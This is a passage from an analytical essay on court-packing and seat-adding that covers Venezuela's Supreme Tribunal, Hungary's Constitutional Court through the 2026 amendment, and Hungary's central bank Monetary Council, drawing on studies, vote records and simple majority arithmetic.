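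Critics often cite a study by Antonio Canova and co-authors, who examined 45,474 of the Tribunal's rulings from the years after the enlargement and found none against the government. Caracas Chronicles' *What's the 45475th stripe to a tiger* (2015) took this count as proof that the court was a farce. Whether the count is literally zero depends on the definition of a government defeat. In October 2005 the Tribunal ruled that the attorney general couldn't sue the newspaper *El Universal* over a critical editorial. In 2007 the Constitutional Chamber reinterpreted an income tax law, which caused sharp tensions with the Assembly's majority. These rulings may lie outside the study's sample, or the researchers may have classified them differently. A handful of exceptions would hardly change the overall pattern.

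A bigger problem is that the count begins after the enlargement, so it can't show how much the enlargement changed. The cases also changed. Casal Hernández reports that constitutional litigation fell once people saw that suing the government was useless. Those who still sued often did so because they had to exhaust the Venezuelan courts before going to the inter-American human rights system. The government might win every case against such plaintiffs for reasons that have little to do with the average merit of their claims.

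Scholars usually rely on Urribarri (2011), *Courts between democracy and hybrid authoritarianism*, for a before-and-after comparison. The article analyses the Constitutional Chamber's rulings statistically and dates the court's capture to 2004 and 2005. It also examines why governments drifting towards authoritarianism keep their courts open, and suggests among other reasons that closing them damages a government's legitimacy and that courts can help to suppress dissent.

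Casal Hernández disputes that date, arguing that the Constitutional Chamber was already siding with the government in the most important cases. A tally of rulings can hide this because it counts a minor defeat for the government the same as a major victory. In November 2002, for example, the Chamber struck down two articles of Chávez's land decree, but the Assembly restored them in 2005 and the Chamber let them stand.

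Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) also put the main break earlier, in 1999. Using annual data from 1960 to 2021, they compared Venezuela with a synthetic control, a mix of other Ibero-American countries weighted so that their combined judicial scores resembled Venezuela's before 1999. They measured the effect as the gap between the two after that. Venezuelan judicial independence fell quickly after the constitutional overhaul and stayed down. They conclude that the 2004 law and later reforms entrenched a collapse that had already begun.

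Their scores come from surveys of experts, whose ratings of earlier years may be influenced by later events, and one of the indicators is court-packing itself. The method can't separate the effects of the twelve new seats from those of the dismissals and other reforms before and after them. But its timing fits what Casal Hernández found in the rulings. The enlargement seems to have completed a capture that was well under way, and to have made the most difference in the chambers that the government didn't yet control.

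In *Court-packing and democratic decay*, Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri caution against generalizing from cases like this one. They argue that packing a court seriously harms liberal democracy in some cases but not others, and that the packers' goals help explain the difference.

### A court that judges its own size

Soon after Chávez signed the law, several prominent jurists asked the Tribunal to strike it down. The Tribunal had about seven months in which it could have done so before the new justices joined. One petitioner, Tulio Álvarez, asked it to block the twelve appointments while it considered his case, but it never answered that request. After the new justices took their seats, Álvarez asked the Tribunal not to rule at all, because he no longer believed it could judge the matter independently.

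In June 2007, the Constitutional Chamber closed the other petitioners' cases without deciding whether the law was constitutional. It said they had lost interest, since they had taken no procedural step for over a year. A justice who disagreed told Human Rights Watch that the petitioners had finished their submissions and were waiting for the court.

The Tribunal had also refused to exclude three justices who held new seats and would have lost them if the law were struck down. One of them, Velázquez Alvaray, had sponsored the law. The Tribunal said their interest in keeping the seats could not possibly influence their decision.

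An independent Constitutional Chamber might have stopped the enlargement in 2004. But the government already had three of the chamber's five votes, so the chamber's power of review was a weak safeguard before the law was drafted. Afterwards, that power protected the enlarged court from attempts to reverse the change.

The opposition faced this problem after it won two-thirds of the National Assembly in December 2015. The outgoing majority immediately filled thirteen seats on the Tribunal that the new Assembly would otherwise have filled a year later. The Electoral Chamber then suspended several newly elected members, which left the opposition short of two-thirds. It still had an ordinary majority, which could add seats under the government's own precedent.

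Jesús Torrealba, the opposition coalition's secretary general, proposed enlarging the Tribunal if it blocked the new Assembly's programme. Caracas Chronicles' *A Note on Supreme Tribunal Reform* pointed out that the Constitutional Chamber could declare the enlargement unconstitutional. It suggested copying the 2004 article word for word and changing only one number, so that the Constitutional Chamber would have fifteen members instead of seven. The eight new members would outvote the seven incumbents by one vote, and to strike down the change, the justices would have to condemn the same wording that had given many of them their jobs.

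That plan could work only if the court cared about contradicting itself. From January 2016 the Constitutional Chamber systematically annulled the Assembly's laws, and Casal Hernández describes it openly rewriting its own precedents and ignoring parts of the constitution that were too clear to reinterpret. The Assembly could pass an enlargement by simple majority but couldn't make it take effect. For the government's opponents, the court's size was now far more entrenched than any two-thirds requirement would have made it, even though the wording of the rule had not changed.

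Human Rights Watch had earlier suggested a remedy that didn't involve adding seats. The Assembly elected in 2010 would hold a two-thirds vote on every justice appointed under the 2004 law, then pass measures allowing the lawful removal of those who failed. According to *Venezuela*, a Human Rights Watch text reprinted by Eurasia Review, the opposition gained ground in 2010, but the outgoing majority changed the appointment procedure and refilled the court before the new members arrived.

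In 2022 the government reversed the enlargement with a reform of the Tribunal's law that reportedly cut the number of justices from thirty-two back to twenty. By then it had little use for the extra twelve seats because it had hardly any opponents left on the bench. In 2024, when Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, claimed victory in a presidential election that the opposition said it had won, he asked the Tribunal to endorse the count. The decision fell to the Electoral Chamber, which in 2004 had ordered the authorities to count the signatures against Chávez. Ghazzaoui (2025) accuses the chamber of helping to carry out a monumental fraud in the 2024 election.

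## Changing who nominates before adding seats at Hungary's Constitutional Court

Hungary's constitution fixed the number of Constitutional Court judges at eleven, whereas Venezuela's left the size of its highest court to a statute. Changing Hungary's number took the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament. In spring 2010, Viktor Orbán's conservative party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP), won enough seats to do that on their own.

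The Constitutional Court, which is separate from Hungary's ordinary courts, can annul laws that conflict with the constitution. In 2010 anyone could ask it to review a law, even without a personal interest in the matter. In *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* (2016), the law professor Zoltán Szente calls it the strongest counterweight to Hungarian governments over the previous two decades.

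Parliament elected the judges by a two-thirds vote, but a parliamentary committee had to nominate them first. Szente describes a committee split equally between government and opposition parties. *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges*, a 2015 study by three Hungarian rights groups (the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee), describes a committee with one member from each party group. Either way, a government needed some opposition support to nominate anyone, and in practice the two sides mostly shared out the seats. When Orbán took office, the court had two vacancies and nine sitting judges. Left-wing parties had nominated four of the nine, right-wing parties had nominated four, and the last was a joint candidate.

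### The order of the changes

In June 2010 the governing parties amended the constitution to give each party seats on the nominating committee in proportion to its size in parliament. They now had a majority on the committee as well as two-thirds of the votes in parliament, so they could choose judges without consulting anyone. Parliament then filled the two vacancies, electing István Stumpf, who had been a minister in Orbán's first government, to one of them on 23 July.

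In October the court annulled a 98 per cent tax that parliament had imposed retroactively on large severance payments. The parliamentary majority responded by taking away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

In 2011 the majority amended the constitution again and raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. Parliament elected five judges in June, and they took their seats on 1 September. Four filled the added seats, and the fifth filled the seat László Trócsányi had vacated the previous October. The majority also gave parliament the right to elect the court's president, whom the judges had previously chosen.

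Two later changes kept the new judges in office longer. From 1 January 2012 the term rose from nine years to twelve, and in December 2013 parliament abolished the age limit of seventy. Windisch (2026) reports in *Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza* that abolishing the limit let five judges elected since 2010 stay on. In the same period the government was trying to make ordinary judges retire at sixty-two instead of seventy.

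The four extra seats were useful to the government only because it had already changed the nomination rule. Suppose the opposition had kept its say and the two sides had shared the new seats equally. Each would have gained two judges and the margin would have stayed the same, as it would have with forty new seats. If the enlarger's allies get a share p of the added seats and its opponents get the rest, the earlier formula for a simple majority becomes:

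s(2p − 1) > n − 2a

When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so no number of seats is enough. When p is three-quarters, the enlarger needs about twice as many seats as if it filled them all.

The government had two-thirds of the votes and could have changed both rules in a single amendment, since the nomination rule only had to change before parliament elected the new judges. But changing the nomination rule first gave the governing parties two judges a year before the enlargement. It also kept the added seats from standing empty while the parties argued over names.

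### What the constitution protected

Setting the number of judges at eleven in the constitution did not protect that number in 2011, because the same two-thirds majority could change it, rewrite the nomination rule, elect the judges and replace the constitution. In the spring of 2011, the majority adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which came into force on 1 January 2012 and describes the court as having fifteen members.

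The majority enlarged the court by amending the old constitution, which had only months left in force, instead of waiting for the new one. Szente sees a political motive in this, because waiting would have let the court in its old composition decide several contentious matters and elect its own president for another three years.

The government said the court needed more judges to handle its workload. The Fundamental Law introduced a German-style constitutional complaint, which allows people to challenge court decisions and laws that affect their own rights, and the government expected many of them. This is a plausible reason, but the new judges arrived four months before the complaints did, and parliament was also abolishing the right of any person to challenge a law whether or not it affected them, which would have reduced the court's work. Even if fifteen judges were necessary, the workload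 can't explain why the opposition had no part in choosing the new ones. Szente calls the enlargement court-packing mainly because the opposition was excluded.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had concerns about how the government was making the new constitution. In March 2011 it advised that a lasting constitution needed a wide debate among parties, civil society and academics, without too rigid a timetable. Szente also lists the Commission among the critics of the changes to the court.

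### Four added seats and seven ordinary vacancies

By the end of 2014 the governing parties had chosen eleven of the fifteen judges. The table shows how they reached that number, and how many judges they would have chosen if the court had stayed at eleven seats and the same vacancies had arisen.

| Date | Judges taking office | Chosen by the governing parties | On a court of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
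| Summer 2010 | Two, in vacant seats | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| September 2011 | Five, four of them in added seats | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| February to April 2013 | Two, in vacant seats | 8 of 15 | 4 of 11 |
| Autumn 2014 | Three, in vacant seats | 11 of 15 | 7 of 11 |

(The total rose by only one in 2013 because one of the two departing judges, Mihály Bihari, was himself a government choice from 2010.)

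The added seats therefore account for four of the eleven judges, and ordinary vacancies for the other seven. The enlargement didn't immediately give the government a majority. With three government choices on a court of eleven, the formula n − 2a gives five, so an immediate majority would have required six new seats. The government may have been content with four because judges served fixed terms, which made most vacancies easy to predict.

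The extra seats gave the governing parties a majority about a year and a half earlier. Their eighth judge out of fifteen took office in April 2013. On a court of eleven they would have needed six judges, and the sixth would have arrived in the autumn of 2014. The government could also keep its majority after more defections, since it could lose three of its eleven judges on a court of fifteen but only one of seven on a court of eleven.

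### How the judges voted

These counts treat every judge the governing parties chose as a supporter. Two studies tested that assumption by working out each judge's position from the published rulings and dissents, because the court doesn't publish its votes.

Szente examined all thirty-seven rulings between the summer of 2010 and 2014 in which the full court reviewed the new majority's legislation and at least one judge disagreed. He scored each judge 1 for a position that supported the government and 0 for one that opposed it, then averaged the scores. The group averages below are calculated from his figures for individual judges.

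| Judges | Number | Average support for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the governing parties since 2010, without Bihari | 8 | 81% |
| Right-wing nominees under the old rule | 3 | 53% |
| Joint candidate | 1 | 43% |
| Left-wing nominees under the old rule | 4 | 15% |

Right-wing nominees chosen under the old rule sided with the government about half the time, compared with four-fifths of the time for those chosen without opposition support. Szente suggests that the opposition's veto had kept the most partisan candidates off the court. But the first group had only three judges, whose individual rates ranged from 36 to 78 per cent, so the averages are only a rough guide.

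The new judges did not always support the government. Stumpf, the former minister, did so in only 45 per cent of cases. Bihari, who had first joined the court years earlier as a Socialist nominee, did so in a quarter of the cases he heard. Szente excludes Bihari when estimating that a new judge had an 81 per cent chance of supporting the government.

Szente's sample probably makes the court look more divided than it was, since it leaves out unanimous cases. But he found only nine of those, and adding them hardly changed most scores. He also had to make some judgement calls, such as counting the majority as pro-government when it annulled a minor detail of a law and the minority wanted to strike down most of it.

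Szente rejects legal conviction as the reason most of the judges voted with a party, because the same groups formed in cases about churches, the press, elections and the courts. He accepts that the left-wing nominees may partly have been defending the rule of law against a government that was dismantling it, but doubts that this can explain why they matched their nominating parties so closely. His method can't show whether a judge agreed with the government, owed it something or hoped for a favour, though the difference hardly matters to a government trying to change a court's decisions.

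The three rights groups chose twenty-three important rulings from September 2011 to September 2014 and asked whether each served the government's probable interests. None of the ten rulings before April 2013 did, compared with ten of the thirteen after it. The groups also studied eight judges elected by the governing parties. Six of them supported the government in more than 80 per cent of cases, Szalay in 57 per cent, and Stumpf in about a third.

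The change in membership isn't the only possible cause of the jump from zero to ten out of thirteen. The groups picked the cases and decided what the government wanted in each. More importantly, at almost the same time, in March 2013, parliament passed the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which wrote into the constitution several measures that the court had struck down. The amendment also repealed the court's rulings from before 2012 and limited its review of constitutional amendments to procedure. After that, even a court with the same judges would have had less ground for ruling against the government.

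The groups' table of published dissents can be used to estimate roughly how much the four added seats mattered. The estimate covers the ten rulings after April 2013 that favoured the government and assumes that every judge who didn't dissent voted with the majority. Without four of the five judges who joined in 2011, the dissenters would have outnumbered the rest in three of the ten. Those three rulings concerned restrictions on campaign posters, the rules for electing Budapest's municipal government, and free speech for members of parliament. In the other seven, no more than four judges dissented, so the government would probably have won on a court of eleven too.

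Judges who vote against the majority don't have to publish a dissent, so some of the seven cases may have been closer than this test shows. Discussion among fewer judges might also have led to different rulings. Still, the test suggests that the added seats decided a few close cases, while the changes to the constitution and the choices of the older judges had much to do with the outcome in the others.

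The government also came close to winning before its appointees held a majority on the court. In 2012 the court voted 8–7 to strike down the law lowering the retirement age of ordinary judges. All five judges who had joined in 2011 dissented, but Bihari, whom the governing parties had elected in 2010, did not.

### A new two-thirds majority in 2026

Fidesz lost power in April 2026 to a new party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar. Tisza won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, but all fifteen judges on the Constitutional Court had joined under earlier governments. If none of them supported Tisza, it could have gained a majority on the court either by adding sixteen judges, for a total of thirty-one, or by replacing eight of the fifteen.

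Tisza chose to replace judges rather than add seats. On 13 July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Fidesz and KDNP stayed away in protest. The amendment kept the court at fifteen members and still required a two-thirds vote to elect them. It cut the term for new judges back to nine years, returned the choice of the court's president to the judges and restored the age limit of seventy. It also restored the court's power to review tax and budget laws.

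There is no public sign that the government considered adding seats again. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which wanted a more thorough change to the court than the government did, recommended ending more judges' terms but did not propose enlarging the court. Ministers may have discussed adding seats privately, but they had little need to do so because their party could end judges' terms by constitutional amendment.

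Reports differ on when the age limit took effect for sitting judges because the text changed. The draft published on 22 June would have removed judges already over seventy on the first day of the month after the amendment came into force, so early reports, including Windisch's, expected them to leave in August. The final text, the Hungarian Parliament's *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), gave them until the first day of the second month. The amendment came into force on 19 July, and the four judges over seventy left on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor. Judges who reach seventy later have to leave on their birthday, under a provision that a committee amendment added in July (Domány, *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból*, 2026).

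Another judge, the former Fidesz defence minister Csaba Hende, lost his seat because the law on the Constitutional Court required judges to be eligible for election to parliament. The amendment barred anyone who had served twelve years in parliament from standing again, and Hende had been a member from 2002 to 2025. Early reports had said he would stay on the court, but on 27 July parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to replace him.

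On 15 September parliament elected five more judges, each by 137 votes to 6, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026). Four took the seats of the judges who had left on 1 September. The fifth was to replace Ágnes Czine, whose twelve-year term ended in November. Fidesz had elected Czine in 2014, and the longer term had kept her on the court for several months after the party lost power.

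That leaves six judges elected under Tisza and nine from earlier years, so the new judges are two short of a majority. They also can't form a quorum alone, because the court needs two-thirds of its sitting members present (Kovács 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*), which is ten when all seats are full. In principle, six judges could stop the court from sitting by staying away.

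The nine are not simply a Fidesz bloc, however. In June seven judges blocked a draft ruling that, according to Windisch, would have sided entirely with President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen and Magyar wanted to remove. It is also unclear whether the six will support Tisza. One of them, Nóra Chronowski, said at her hearing that she would regard annulling a law as a sign that the constitutional reform had succeeded.

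### The dispute over the removals

The government presented the age limit as restoring an old safeguard. In its official reasons, quoted in Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), it noted that judges had to retire at seventy from the court's founding until 2013. It described abolishing that limit as a hidden way of keeping judges whom one side had chosen alone, and called its return necessary and proportionate.

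Fidesz politicians called the removals a decapitation of the court. On 22 July the party and KDNP asked the court to annul much of the amendment, arguing that parliament had used its power to amend the constitution to make decisions aimed at a small, closed group. They also wanted the European Union's Court of Justice to consider the shortened terms. The Constitutional Court rejected all their petitions on 17 August without examining the substance, mainly because it had no power to do so. Fidesz's Fourth Amendment had largely confined it to procedural questions in such cases. Fourteen of the fifteen judges then on the court had joined before Tisza came to power.

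Some critics of the old government objected too. Human Rights Watch accepted in *Hungary* (2026) that Magyar's government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's "arbitrary stacking" of state institutions, but said the plan lacked due process. It compared the age limit to Fidesz's attempt to retire ordinary judges at sixty-two, which the EU's Court of Justice found unlawful in 2012.

The comparison is uncomfortable for the government, even though seventy is a common retirement age for judges in Europe and sixty-two is not. At least three of the four judges had joined the court in 2020 or later, when there was no age limit, so they had good reason to expect twelve years in office. An age limit also removes judges without any inquiry into their conduct, whereas the editors of Fundamentum, a human rights journal, thought an official should be removed only if a proper procedure had proved that the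 person helped the slide into autocracy.

In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee supported removing judges but objected to the government's test, arguing that the problem was how judges had joined the court, not their age. It recommended ending the term of every judge whom the former majority had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, and allowing those judges to stand again. This would have removed more judges, but on a ground that applied equally to all of them. The Committee acknowledged that the government's version disturbed the court less and kept it working.

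Both sides of this argument can find support in the Venice Commission's advice on similar problems in Poland. The Commission regards security of tenure as a means of protecting the rule of law, so tenure can be set aside when restoring the rule of law requires it. But the reasons must be clear and public, consultation must be broad, the harm to the judges must be proportionate, and their successors must be chosen independently. The Commission has also found that people whose appointments were unconstitutional can't rely on constitutional guarantees of tenure. This finding is harder to apply in Hungary, where the Helsinki Committee concedes that the judges' elections complied with the rules then in force. The objection is to how Fidesz had rewritten those rules.

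Tisza's amendment looks weakest on consultation and on the choice of successors. The public had five days to comment on the draft, and the explanation of the court's new rules did little more than restate them. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) argues that parliament should also have given the opposition a meaningful part in choosing judges, with safeguards against using it to stall appointments. In September the far-right party Mi Hazánk, the only opposition party to take part, proposed five candidates, and the parliamentary committee supported none of them.

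## Adding seats to Hungary's interest-rate committee

The Monetary Council of Hungary's central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), sets the country's interest rates. Fidesz first changed the rule for nominating the council's members and later added seats, much as it did with the Constitutional Court. Unlike the court, the council publishes how each member voted, so anyone can check whether the added seats changed a decision. They seem to have changed none during the dispute over interest rates in 2012 and early 2013. The government already had its majority by then, because four members' terms had run out together in March 2011.

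### The Council in 2010

The Council sets the base rate, the central bank's main interest rate, which influences the rates commercial banks charge their customers. The Council's primary legal objective is price stability, which in practice meant aiming for 3 per cent inflation. The central bank must also support the government's economic policy, unless this endangers price stability.

According to Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Annual Report 2010*, the Council had five to seven members: the governor, who chaired it, the deputy governors, and up to four external members whom the president of Hungary appointed for six years. The government could send a representative, who had no vote. At rate meetings, the members discussed the economy, the chair put their proposals to a vote, and the majority decided.

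In 2010 the Council was full. The governor was András Simor and the deputies were Ferenc Karvalits and Júlia Király. The external members were Tamás Bánfi, Péter Bihari, Csaba Csáki and Judit Neményi. The bank nominated two of the external members and the prime minister nominated the other two, according to XpatLoop's *Fidesz To Change Central Bank Act In Hungary* (2010). All four external members' terms ended in March 2011.

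In late 2004, a Socialist-led coalition amended the central bank law so that the prime minister could nominate two members, who could vote at the next meeting, according to HVG's *MNB Cuts Rate As Gov't Amends Central Bank Law*. Three coalition MPs, apparently during the same reform, proposed raising the membership from 7–9 to 9–11, according to GlobalCapital's *Hungarian MPs propose changes in central bank law*. Nine people still voted in January 2009, based on the figures in Portfolio's *Two policymakers support 100-bp rate cut at January MPC meeting* (2009). By 2010, the Council had shrunk to seven under a law passed in 2007.

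### Four vacancies at once

Fidesz changed the nomination rule before the four external members' terms ended. Parliament voted 286 to 60 to let one of its committees choose all four, according to Central Banking's *Budapest wrests control to name external rate-setters*. The bank lost its two nominations, and the governing parties could fill all four seats.

Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the ECB was "very unsatisfied" and hinted that the European Commission might sue. Diplomacy & Trade's *Trichet legal threat will not stop central bank reshuffle* (2011) quotes analysts at Goldman Sachs who expected the appointments to go ahead anyway. Parliament was due to vote the following week, but a court case might take two years. The analysts thought the new members would probably keep their seats even if Hungary lost.

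The new members were Andrea Bártfai-Mager, Ferenc Gerhardt, János Cinkotai and György Kocziszky. Parliament confirmed the last two in March 2011, and Kocziszky was to start on 5 April, according to Central Banking's *Hungary selects final two external rate-setters*. The government's choices now held four of the seven seats. With n = 7 and a = 4, n − 2a is −1, so the government needed no new seats as long as its four choices voted together.

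The Council was vulnerable because the terms of all four external members ended in the same month. Magyar Nemzeti Bank later asked for staggered appointments. If one of the four six-year terms had ended every eighteen months, a four-year parliament would have filled two or three of the seats, and its appointees could have gained a majority only if the governor or a deputy governor had also left.

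### The act of December 2011

On 30 December 2011 parliament passed a new central bank act, which took effect two days later. The act raised the Council's maximum size from seven members to nine and allowed a third deputy governor. According to Global Finance's *Central Bank Independence Is Under Threat*, it also let the prime minister choose the deputies, whom the governor had previously nominated.

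The Hungarian lawyer István Gárdos (2012) points out that the act also moved powers from the governor to the Council, which could now decide almost anything within the bank's remit and control how its decisions were carried out. A majority on the Council therefore had more power than before. Changing the act would take a qualified majority in parliament, so a later government with a bare majority couldn't bring the number of members back down.

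The ECB adopted its first opinion on the plan, CON/2011/104, on 14 December. The government then put a revised draft before parliament, and the ECB responded with a second opinion, CON/2011/106, on 22 December, eight days before the final vote. In its press release on the second opinion, the ECB (2011) complained of constant changes in the membership of the MNB's decision-making bodies. It said the government was now adding members to the Council, and possibly a deputy governor, "without due consideration of the MNB's needs". The ECB was concerned that the increase could serve to influence the MNB's decisions, but it did not say that this was the government's aim.

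The ECB also counted three major revisions of the central bank law in eighteen months. Gárdos, counting amendments of every size, found ten in two years.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán replied that the government had met most of the ECB's requirements. It had not met the one on enlargement, according to China Daily's *Hungarian parliament passes central bank law* (2011). The Hungarian central bank also objected, saying that the 2007 law had settled on five to seven members because international research and practice favoured that size for a country like Hungary. It saw no need for a third deputy governor, because two had managed since 2007 and it did not think its new power to issue decrees on risks to the financial system required another.

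A council of nine had been setting Hungarian interest rates less than three years earlier, so the number nine is weak evidence of an improper motive. The timing is more suspicious, since the government had been attacking the bank's policy and its governor for over a year.

### What the government withdrew

Hungary was seeking a loan of €15–20 billion from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the central bank law was an obstacle. The EU's delegation had left the talks in mid-December, partly because of the bill, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Hungarian Parliament passes controversial Central Bank Act* (2011). The IMF's *2011 Article IV Report Hungary* (2012) found that the changes raised "serious concerns, both in terms of process and content". On 17 January 2012 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings, partly over the bank's independence.

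In April the government sent parliament a set of amendments. Agence Europe's *Amended central bank law examined by Hungarian parliament* (2012) lists what it was giving up:

- A government representative would no longer attend Council meetings.
- The Council would no longer have to send the government its agenda.
- Provisions on approving Council members, and on dissolving the Council if Hungary adopted the euro, would go.
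- The constitution would no longer provide for merging the bank with the financial supervisor, a plan that would have placed a new president above the governor.

The ban on attendance seems to have taken effect, since the Council's minutes list an economy ministry official at the January and February 2012 meetings but none at meetings from August onwards.

The amendments left the larger Council in place. The central bank noted this in its comments on them and repeated its objection. Hungary's Ministry for National Economy nevertheless maintained that the law would comply with EU law once the amendments passed, with only the pay of the sitting governor and deputies still in dispute.

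The legal basis of the ECB's objections may explain why Hungary dropped the merger plan but kept the extra seats. The statute of the European System of Central Banks limits the grounds for dismissing a governor, and the ECB could argue that demoting Simor under the merger plan would breach it. Its objection to the added seats rested only on the general principle of independence and a concern about how the government might use them.

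Parliament approved a new version of the merger in September 2013, after the government's own choice had become governor, and it took effect on 1 October. Budapest Business Journal's *ECB cites concerns over MNB-PSzÁF merger* reports the ECB's remaining concerns about independence, which came too late to affect the vote.

### When the new seats filled up

The two added seats stayed empty for more than fourteen months. It is unclear why. The government may not have wanted to upset the loan talks, and from August 2012 it was getting the rate cuts it wanted without filling the seats.

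The government filled both seats in March 2013, as Simor's six-year term ended. Orbán's economy minister, György Matolcsy, became governor, and the governing parties' MPs on the economic committee also approved Ádám Balog as third deputy governor, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Matolcsy named new Central Bank governor* (2013). Gyula Pleschinger became the fifth external member. He had been a state secretary at the economy ministry until then, the Visegrad Group (2019) notes.

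Nine members therefore voted on 26 March 2013. Karvalits's term then expired, Király resigned, and Orbán nominated Gerhardt to move from an external seat to Király's post. This would leave the Council with seven members for its April meeting, according to Budapest Business Journal's *PM nominates Ferenc Gerhardt as MNB deputy governor*. In September a parliamentary committee considered two more candidates, László Windisch and Csaba Kandrács, according to the Országgyűlés' *Jegyzőkönyv* (2013), and by May 2014 the Council again had nine members. The Orange Files' *National Bank of Hungary* reported in 2018 that all nine had joined since Fidesz came to power. The legal maximum was still nine in 2020, according to Magyar Nemzeti Bank.

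### Who outvoted whom

The published votes show how the external members and the bank's leadership divided at ten meetings.

| Meeting | Result | External members | Governor and deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2012 | Held at 7.00%, 4–3 | Four to hold | Three to raise to 7.50% |
| 28 February 2012 | Held at 7.00%, 6–1 | Three to hold, one to cut | Three to hold |
| 24 July 2012 | Held at 7.00%, 5–2 | Two to hold, two to cut | Three to hold |
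| 28 August 2012 | Cut to 6.75%, 4–3 | Four to cut | Three to hold |
| September to December 2012 | Four more cuts, to 5.75%, each 4–3 | Four to cut | Three to hold |
| 26 February 2013 | Cut to 5.25%, 4–3 | Four to cut | Three to hold |
| 26 March 2013 | Cut to 5.00%, 7–2 | Five to cut | Two to cut, two to hold |

Patria.cz's *Hungary central bank surprises keeps rates on hold* reported that the January hold surprised financial markets, which had expected a rise to 7.50 per cent. Gárdos wrote soon afterwards that many people attributed the hold to the external members. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting* (2012) confirmed that all four had voted to hold, against Simor, Karvalits and Király. The minutes for August to December 2012 and for February 2013 show the same four members voting against the same three.

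The external members outvoted the governor and both deputies seven times. Each time, only seven members voted and both added seats were empty. The government got all seven results because the nomination rule had changed and four terms had expired.

The four did not always vote together at first. In December 2011, with all of them in office, the Council raised the base rate by half a percentage point, as Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2011) announced. If all seven members voted, at least one of the four must have supported the increase. In February 2012, only Cinkotai wanted a cut. Kocziszky had joined Cinkotai by July, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Monetary Council Wary Of Inflation Risks* (2012), but Bártfai-Mager and Gerhardt still sided with the governor.

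Extra allies might have helped the government in those early votes, but two would not have been enough. If it had filled the new seats in January 2012 with people who always voted for lower rates, the February vote would still have been six to three against a cut, and the July vote five to four against. This count leaves out the possibility that the newcomers would have persuaded a colleague. The March 2013 vote, the first with nine members, was seven to two, and without Balog and Pleschinger it would have been five to two. The majority was already safer by then because Matolcsy had replaced Simor.

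The two added seats protected the government's majority against defections. While Simor was governor, a single defection could have reversed a 4–3 vote. With two more allies, it would have taken two. But the government filled the seats two years after it had gained a majority, when it had little need for this protection. The seats added to the Constitutional Court, by contrast, gave it a majority there about a year and a half earlier than it would otherwise have had one.

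The third deputy may have mattered more for his control of staff than for his vote. In her resignation letter, reported in Diplomacy & Trade's *Central bank deputy governor resigns in protest* (2013), Király complained that Matolcsy had put the staff who prepare the Council's decisions under a deputy (Balog) without enough theoretical knowledge or practical experience. Control over the forecasts that members read before a vote could influence the result. But Karvalits's term ended that same month, so Matolcsy could soon have given the job to Karvalits's replacement without adding a third deputy.

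### Were the rate cuts sound?

The members who voted for the cuts had an economic case. Hungary was in recession, and they thought demand was too weak for companies to raise prices much. They attributed high inflation mainly to tax increases and to food and oil prices, and expected it to fade without high interest rates. The risk premium that investors demanded for holding Hungarian assets had also fallen. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *The Monetary Council's statement on macroeconomic developments and its monetary policy assessment* gives much the same reasons.

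Simor's side also had a case against cutting rates. Inflation was 5.8 per cent in July 2012 and 6.6 per cent in September, about twice the target. Simor, Karvalits and Király feared that companies would pass on their rising costs and that people would come to expect high inflation. They also doubted that lower rates could revive an economy with structural problems. The bank's staff forecast in September was consistent with leaving the rate at 6.75 per cent, and 16 of the 19 economists Reuters polled before the August meeting had expected no change. According to Business Recorder, Simor promised afterwards to keep making decisions within the inflation-targeting framework.

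The surge in inflation that the minority feared had not come by December 2014. Inflation dropped below 3 per cent by February 2013, and the Council went on cutting its rate until July 2014, when it reached 2.10 per cent, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Rate-setters voted unanimously to hold at November meeting*. In December 2014 prices were 0.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, while the economy had grown by 3.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to CentralBankNews.info. Some of the fall in inflation had causes other than the Council's policy, including the government's order to cut household energy prices, which some Council members had said would only push inflation into later years.

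None of this shows who controlled the Council. The government wanted lower rates, and the weak economy gave independent members good reasons to want them too, so loyal and independent members could have cast the same votes throughout 2012. A central bank faces a harder test when high inflation justifies raising rates but the government wants them low. A bank that would give in then is not independent, even if the economy does well in the meantime. A good inflation figure doesn't address the ECB's concern, which was about how the government could influence the Council.

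Even supporters of the government did not always describe the bank as independent. When the Council cut the rate at Matolcsy's first meeting, a columnist in the pro-government newspaper Magyar Nemzet welcomed a bank that would now help the government boost the economy, according to XpatLoop's *Xpat Opinion* (2013). The next cut, in April 2013, was unanimous, according to XpatLoop's *Monetary Council Solid On Rate Cuts In Hungary* (2013). But in May 2014 Cinkotai, the earliest advocate of lower rates, and Pleschinger, who had come straight from the economy ministry, opposed a further small cut that Matolcsy supported. They lost by seven votes to two, according to mfor.hu.

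## Adding seats by referendum, and then again, in Turkey

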